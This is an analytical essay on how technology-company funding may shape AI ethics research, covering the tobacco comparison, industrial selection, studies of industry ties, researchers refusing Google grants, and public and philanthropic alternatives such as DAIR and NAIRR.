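Abdalla and Abdalla give two reasons for choosing tobacco as their comparison. The industry's history is well documented, so researchers know what to look for. The pair also wanted to use readers' disgust. Early readers had been defensive and could not see how funding might sway research, and they found that people engaged more critically once tobacco came up. The first reason is a good one. Disgust may persuade readers, but it adds no evidence, and it can carry over to practices that have no real counterpart in tobacco.

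"The Grey Hoodie Project" admits several limits to its comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. It is easier to show that cigarettes kill someone than that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy, and technology companies often only supply tools that others, such as police forces, use. Academics also need the companies' permission to study many of their systems, so even a well-meaning critic may have to accept a conflict of interest. Another difference is that tobacco companies were trying to cast doubt on one conclusion, that smoking causes cancer, which they had privately accepted. AI ethics covers many separate questions, and most of them have no settled answer that could be used to judge whether the research is distorted.

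Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that some researchers received the paper's tobacco analogy well, while academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" before another conference accepted it. That criticism misreads the argument, because a conspiracy requires intent and the brothers explicitly decline to allege any. However, they invited the criticism by naming their paper after a secret tobacco programme.

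Other academics told the brothers that peer review was enough to protect the field. The brothers answered that biology and public health also have peer review, and that neither treated it as a solution to tobacco money. This seems right, because reviewers never see studies that weren't done for lack of money.

### Industrial selection

Many scientists resent the suggestion that a grant has bought their opinions, and they may be right to. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how company money can bias a field without changing any researcher's mind.

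Their historical case is about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s many cardiologists believed that these drugs would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth, who had held his views before they funded him. These researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until scientists without company funding used their method too. When Winkle found possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate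 the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner use the term "industrial selection" to describe how a company can bias a field by funding researchers whose methods already favour it, without interfering with their results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 researchers study the harms of a product and each completes one study a year. Half use method A, which finds harm in 20 percent of studies, and half use method B, which finds it in 60 percent. In AI ethics, A might be a statistical test of a program and B a set of interviews with the people it affects. A company then gives the A researchers enough money to double their output. Later, universities fill the 90 posts in proportion to how much each group has published, and the company again pays to double the A researchers' output.

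| Stage | Studies using A | Studies using B | Studies that report harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 45 | 45 | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| The company doubles A's output | 90 | 45 | 45 of 135 (33%) |
| Universities hire by output; the company doubles A's output again | 120 | 30 | 42 of 150 (28%) |

Everyone in this example is honest, and each method finds harm as often at the end as at the beginning. Even if the company stopped paying after the universities had hired, researchers who use method A would still hold 60 of the 90 posts, and the literature would still report harm 33 percent of the time instead of 40. The arithmetic doesn't show which method is more accurate. If A were, the company's money would have moved the literature closer to the truth.

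Holman and Bruner built a computer model of the same process, with 20 researchers choosing between a better and a worse treatment. The researchers in the model follow the evidence and ignore who pays them, but newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. The more money a company gave to researchers whose methods made the worse treatment look good, the less often the group settled on the better one. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because it rewarded output that the company had paid for. The agency helped only when it left company-funded work out of its assessments.

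The process needs a variety of methods, careers that depend on output, and a funder that picks researchers whose work favours it. AI ethics clearly has a variety of methods, and computer scientists, like most academics, compete on publications. It is much less certain that technology companies choose their grantees this way. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) takes a middle position that would weaken the link between grants and careers. It accepts that companies may fund research areas, but argues that they should give the money to organisations instead of named individuals, and that universities should not count it as a sign of good performance.

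Industrial selection also limits what a funded researcher's defence can prove. Borghi (2017), a law professor at Bournemouth University, wrote that a Google award had not prevented him from being very critical of the company, for instance in a book on copyright and mass digitisation. The money paid for part of a doctoral studentship on digitising cultural heritage, and he acknowledged that Google had a material interest in the subject. His account is good evidence that the award didn't silence him, but it can't show how Google chose among its applicants. However, a company that funds its critics is selecting less strictly than the drug companies did.

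### What larger studies add

The best data on selection come from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Unlike the Grey Hoodie survey, this study counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, which go back three to five years. It found that 49 percent of the papers had such a tie, and only 20 percent gave readers any indication of one.

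The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Papers with company ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether this pattern came from industrial selection or from researchers changing their topics to please a funder. Famous scientists may also attract company support because they are famous.

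*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is a much larger but less precise study of AI research. It covers the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and, despite its title, counts any corporate funder, large or small. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies supported 51 percent of papers between 2018 and 2022, about five times as many as companies did.

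The 10 percent figure and the 58 percent in the Grey Hoodie survey measure different things, since many professors receive a company award at some point but most papers don't depend on one. The 10 percent is a minimum because acknowledgements omit undeclared money and don't reliably record free computing power or data.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. The study also reports a wider gap in high-impact papers, 12 percent of company-funded papers against 4 percent of those with other funding, but this measure divides a citation index by the number of papers, which favours the smaller group. Companies may be backing researchers who were already successful, or topics already popular. Either way, the work they fund is more visible, which is one of the conditions for industrial selection. But the study covers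 AI research in general and doesn't separate out ethics papers. Its data also end in 2022, so they miss the boom that followed ChatGPT's release late that year.

Researchers can also depend on companies without taking their grants. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language technology. Researchers had used at least one pretrained model in 87 of them, and companies produce nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues state that this does not prove capture. Researchers can still decide what to do with a company's model, but an academic who refuses every company grant may need such a model to get a paper accepted.

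### The refusals of 2021

After Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, some academics turned its money down, though fewer than the publicity suggested. On 10 March 2021, Google offered Luke Stark a grant to study how companies are introducing AI that detects emotions. He declined it two days later "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". A Google spokesperson said the company had made more than 6,500 grants to outsiders in 15 years and Stark was the first person to refuse one, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, *Google wants to give researchers money*. *Announcing the 2021 Research Scholar Program Recipients* (Saei, 2021) reports 77 awards in the round that Stark gave up. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 in 2018, said he would no longer accept Google funding, but he had no offer to turn down. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor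 at Cornell, stayed away from a Google event.

FAccT's break with Google was limited. The conference's executive committee decided that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community", VentureBeat reported, and said it would revise its policy for the following year. The decision did not extend to DeepMind, a sponsor with the same parent company. Gebru had co-founded the conference, but its sponsorship co-chair said she took no part in the decision. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a much larger meeting, remained open to Google sponsorship.

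On 10 May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, ended their sponsorship relationship with Google until it addressed the harm they said it had caused. They also asked the company to allow research critical of its products.

These were protests against how Google had treated its employees, and they don't show that the academics thought its grants had been biasing their work. Stark told Google he looked forward to collaborating again once it had put things right. His case is also weak evidence against the view that companies fund only research that is harmless to them. Three months after Gebru's exit, Google was still willing to pay a scholar of AI's social effects to examine a controversial use of the technology, and the study he refused the money for might have been critical of the industry.

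He could afford to because his department was well enough funded. Many others can't, and Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that this is why so little changes. He said many academics care about the issue, but whoever acts first loses the money while everyone else keeps it. Google has continued to give grants. Google (2025) announced awards of up to $100,000 each for 56 academic projects, in areas including AI safety and digital trust, and paired every recipient with a sponsor from its research staff.

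## Public funding as the alternative

If companies can veto their employees' research and their grants create conflicts of interest, someone else has to pay for AI ethics research. In a December 2021 Guardian op-ed, *For truly ethical AI, its research must be independent from big tech*, Gebru argued that governments should fund it.

### Gebru's argument

When people ask Gebru which rules would protect them from unsafe AI, she starts with labour protection and antitrust law, not public funding. Labour protection would make it safer for employees to speak up about harm, and antitrust law would curb the power of the companies they work for, but neither would fund research.

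Gebru's case for public funding comes from her own fundraising. While raising money for her new research institute, she noticed that the leaders of the big technology companies also had great influence over large philanthropic foundations and government plans for AI research. Someone who leaves a company to criticise it may therefore have to ask the same circle for grants. The stakes are also higher than in the old job, because a director who offends a funder puts everyone's job at the institute at risk. Labour law gives employees who organise some protection, however inadequate, but an institute has none if its funder withdraws. She concludes that governments should provide an independent source of money for AI research institutes, with an agenda set by neither Big Tech nor the military.

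Her claim about overlapping circles has some support. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. He also asked Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab about funding a professor who later became a consultant to the Pentagon's innovation board. But Schmidt is only one donor, and philanthropic money also comes from outside Silicon Valley. Of the four foundations that first backed Gebru's institute, only the Kapor Center owes its wealth to software, while the other three owe theirs to cars, insurance and finance.

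Her argument about the law is stronger. A foundation can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. But public science agencies generally publish their criteria and have other scientists review proposals, so a critic of the industry at least has a procedure to rely on.

Gnewuch and Ruas's figures show that AI research in general is not short of public and non-profit money. Gebru wants a scarcer kind of funding that keeps whole institutes going while they work on questions the industry would not choose.

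### Governments as funders

Governments also use AI, for instance in policing and war. A researcher who studies those uses on a government grant has the same kind of conflict of interest as one who studies Google on a Google grant. The four-part test misses this conflict because its criteria concern only the company's consent. Gebru's condition about the military addresses part of it.

One new American programme fails that condition. On 1 June 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for basic research, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge. According to Granted AI (2026), a company that sells software for writing grant applications, the programme will make awards of $750,000 to $3 million for university research on "the AI problems the national security community considers most pressing". A nonprofit will administer it under the joint control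 of DARPA, NSF and a government centre for AI standards. Granted AI adds that commercial AI companies will supply computing power and access to their models. The research may well be good, but the military helps set the questions and the companies control much of the evidence.

An industry can also influence public research funding through politicians. In the 1990s Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with elected officials on wording in a US spending bill that would bar funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla describe this tactic only for tobacco, but any industry with allies in a legislature could try it.

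Public money is often mixed with company money from the start. Amazon and NSF co-sponsored a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI", so a seller of AI helped to pay for research that carried a public agency's name. How much this matters depends on who picked the projects. If NSF's reviewers chose them without Amazon, the company could not favour work it liked, though it could still decide whether to pay for another round.

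Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry, is mainly a government project. The federal and Ontario governments announced up to C$100 million for it in 2017. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that Vector has largely kept quiet about ethical problems at the companies that fund it, although it employs some of the best-known researchers on fairness. They concede that the funding may not be the reason. Research institutes seldom issue statements about particular companies, so Vector's silence is weak evidence that its funders influence it. Vector's support for Mohamed Abdalla shows that mixed funding can pay for sharp criticism of corporate funding.

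### Gebru's own institute

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as the institute's funders. The Next Web put the initial budget at $3.7 million.

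In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* (Communications of the ACM), Gebru and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, describe two projects that show what such an institute can do. Raesetje Sefala built an image dataset for studying racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods, work that Gebru says is very hard to publish in computer science. Milagros Miceli studied people in Argentina and Bulgaria who label data for AI systems. The workers in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees who had to work in English, though most spoke Arabic. Miceli could learn about the industry from its workers without a company's permission, but they are unlikely to know what a company's internal tests found.

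The interviewer asked Gebru how DAIR copes with technology executives supporting or even leading many philanthropic organisations. She said most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted, so it could spend them as it saw fit. But she didn't know how long they would last, and she wanted DAIR to earn its own money so that losing one funder would not be "a big deal".

The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute's grants since then have been fairly large but short. The Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million for the two years to September 2025 (*Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*) and another $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (*General Support*). The MacArthur Foundation awarded $800,000 in 2025 for general operating costs over a year and ten months (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). A longer Ford grant provides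 $1 million until July 2028, but it is for a cooperative of start-ups that work on African languages (*Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*).

Ford gave $3.35 million of the $4.15 million in these four grants. DAIR can keep its staff without the consent of the companies it studies, so it passes the livelihood part of the four-part test. But Ford could badly damage DAIR by withdrawing its funding, and so could a single government agency that replaced Ford. Several funders with different interests would protect DAIR better than one funder of any kind, and one of them could be public.

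Philanthropy tied to AI companies has grown much larger than DAIR. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 organisations (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The money is for community services, the arts and local journalism, and recipients may use any company's AI or none. The grants are not for ethics research, and nothing suggests that they buy silence. But Gebru's worry about offending a funder now applies to many groups that might otherwise have criticised OpenAI freely.

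### Computing power

Salaries are only part of the cost. The Stochastic Parrots paper needed almost no computing power, but a researcher who wants to train a large model, or test one thoroughly, needs a lot. The US government tries to meet this need through the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers, data and models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students have used it since 2024.

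One objection is that the resource could channel public money to cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing power available to rent, so a government that wants to provide a lot of it quickly will be tempted to buy from them. Two public universities, the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin, will run the resource's new operations centre, as Jamison (2026) reported in September in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. This only partly answers the objection, because companies are still involved. OpenMined's *Two Years In* counts 28 private-sector partners alongside 14 federal agencies, including DARPA and the Department of Defense, and notes a 2025 provision that would let the programme accept private donations. A company that donates computing power doesn't receive public money for it, but researchers come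 to rely on a gift that the company can withdraw.

In August 2026 NSF announced a further $100 million for regional computing hubs, in partnership with state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy. Neither programme is specifically for AI ethics. One of the projects NSF highlights trains an AI model for agriculture. Ethics researchers can apply, but more computing power won't let them see how a company built or tested its product.

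Germany provides a small example of the same dependence in publicly funded research. Its education ministry funds the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, a programme that supported *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), a study of what people in the FAccT community want from their conference. One subject was the conference's relationship with industry. Google supplied the computing resources free of charge, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped to sort the participants' statements by theme. It is hard to see how this could have changed the votes.

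### Other remedies

Abdalla and Abdalla want to require financial independence of anyone who claims to study how technology companies' products affect society. Since that may take a long time, they also suggest smaller steps. The table compares their main proposals, a public funding registry, and Gebru's proposal for public grants.

| Remedy | What it would secure | What companies would still control |
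|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of funding | Readers can see a conflict of interest | Their choice of grantees; access to evidence |
| A public funding registry | Researchers can measure which topics and methods companies pay for | Their choice of grantees; access to evidence |
| Company money pooled in a central body | Companies no longer choose the grantees | The size of the pool; access to evidence |
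| Ethics research outside computer science departments | Ethics posts don't depend on a department's company grants | Access to evidence |
| Access to company systems required by law | Evidence | Any grants they give to the researchers who use it |
| Public grants | Livelihood, and a choice of question within the agency's priorities | Access to evidence |

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures. Some organisations already disclose their funders. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, publishes a list by year, which includes NSF, many foundations and an ethics laboratory that IBM set up with the University of Notre Dame. Abdalla and Abdalla ask every researcher to post their funding too, along with their past affiliations. They don't expect disclosure to be enough, and agree with a health ethicist who argues that cutting financial ties matters more than declaring them.

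A registry would help research on capture more than scattered web pages do. With complete records, surveys like the Grey Hoodie Project's would no longer have to leave people out, and researchers could test for industrial selection.

Pooling company money would directly address industrial selection. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies might give only to national funding bodies or to departments, never to individual researchers. The central body would have to ignore company-funded output when choosing grantees, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Companies could also stop contributing if they disliked the results, unless the law required them to contribute. Foundations have built their own pool. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten founding partners, including MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, and announces a further $10 million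 open call. The foundations control this money, but Omidyar Network's share comes from the founder of eBay, so the pool is not entirely separate from the technology industry.

Moving ethics research out of computer science would let departments keep taking company money for technical work. But technical and ethical work overlap. A test for bias in a hiring program is both, and someone would have to decide which rules apply to it. Separation is also hard to reconcile with another of the brothers' recommendations, that computer scientists should seek out "antagonistic thinkers" and listen to them, because they would meet fewer of these critics if the critics worked in another department.

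Public grants don't give researchers access to companies' closed systems, so grant-funded studies of those systems are mostly guesswork. Only a legal right of access would fix this. Abdalla and Abdalla believe that well-designed legislation could force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Such a law would have to specify who qualifies and how to protect users' data, and companies would resist disclosing trade secrets. Researchers would also need public funding, because a right of access is of little use without paid time to use it.

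Gebru told Communications of the ACM that technology companies should have to show that their products are safe, as makers of food, toys, cars and medicine do. This would be another way to get evidence, because companies would have to collect data they might otherwise avoid. But they would probably run or commission the studies themselves, and drug companies' trials show that requiring tests does not make them independent.

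### The cost of refusing company money

FAccT still took company money after its break with Google in 2021. Dudy and colleagues later asked people in its community what they wanted. Between 26 June and 1 August 2025, 128 people voted on 59 short statements, most of which other participants had written. They could agree, disagree or pass.

Respondents were divided on industry money. Thirty-four percent agreed that big corporations should not sponsor FAccT, and 43 percent disagreed. A milder statement, that the conference should take only as much industry funding as it needs to operate, had more support, with 38 percent agreeing, 28 percent disagreeing and the rest passing. Respondents most clearly rejected a proposal to keep sponsorship to a minimum "by no longer providing financial support to any attendees", with 72 percent disagreeing and 3 percent agreeing.

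That last figure needs careful interpretation. Between 51 and 80 people voted on the proposal, which combined sponsorship with help for poorer attendees, so someone who wanted the help but disliked sponsorship would have had to vote against it. The result shows that people valued the support, but not necessarily that they approved of the sponsors. In a smaller vote, 69 percent called financial support for attendees "a paramount expression of our values". Wanting to include people who can't afford the trip can thus become a reason to accept company money.

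Participation in the vote was also voluntary. The number of voters equalled about 6.5 percent of the membership of FAccT's main online discussion channel, and because voting was anonymous, someone could have voted twice from different devices. The study is still a useful check on more visible evidence, such as the standing ovation given to a member who raised concerns about corporate funding at the 2025 conference's public meeting. Dudy and colleagues, who were there, note that the applause suggested much broader agreement than the vote did. People may be more candid in an anonymous vote, or different people may have taken part.

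Travel grants are cheap compared with research institutes or computing centres. Public agencies or foundations could pay for them without first settling the larger arguments. FAccT could then decide about sponsors without making its poorer members bear the cost.

### Gebru's position in 2026

Gebru remains critical of AI companies. In September 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology rooted in justice, according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026). The next day, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused the heads of leading AI companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture.

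Gebru's fullest recent statement on research funding is in *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), a Scientific American interview published in June. Asked what American science needs to change, she said that its incentives must be "decoupled from corporations or the military" and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". In 2021 she had said that governments should provide it, but this time she named no funder. Instead, she spoke about what small organisations can do with little money, citing Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages and built its own computing cluster to avoid using Google's or Amazon's.
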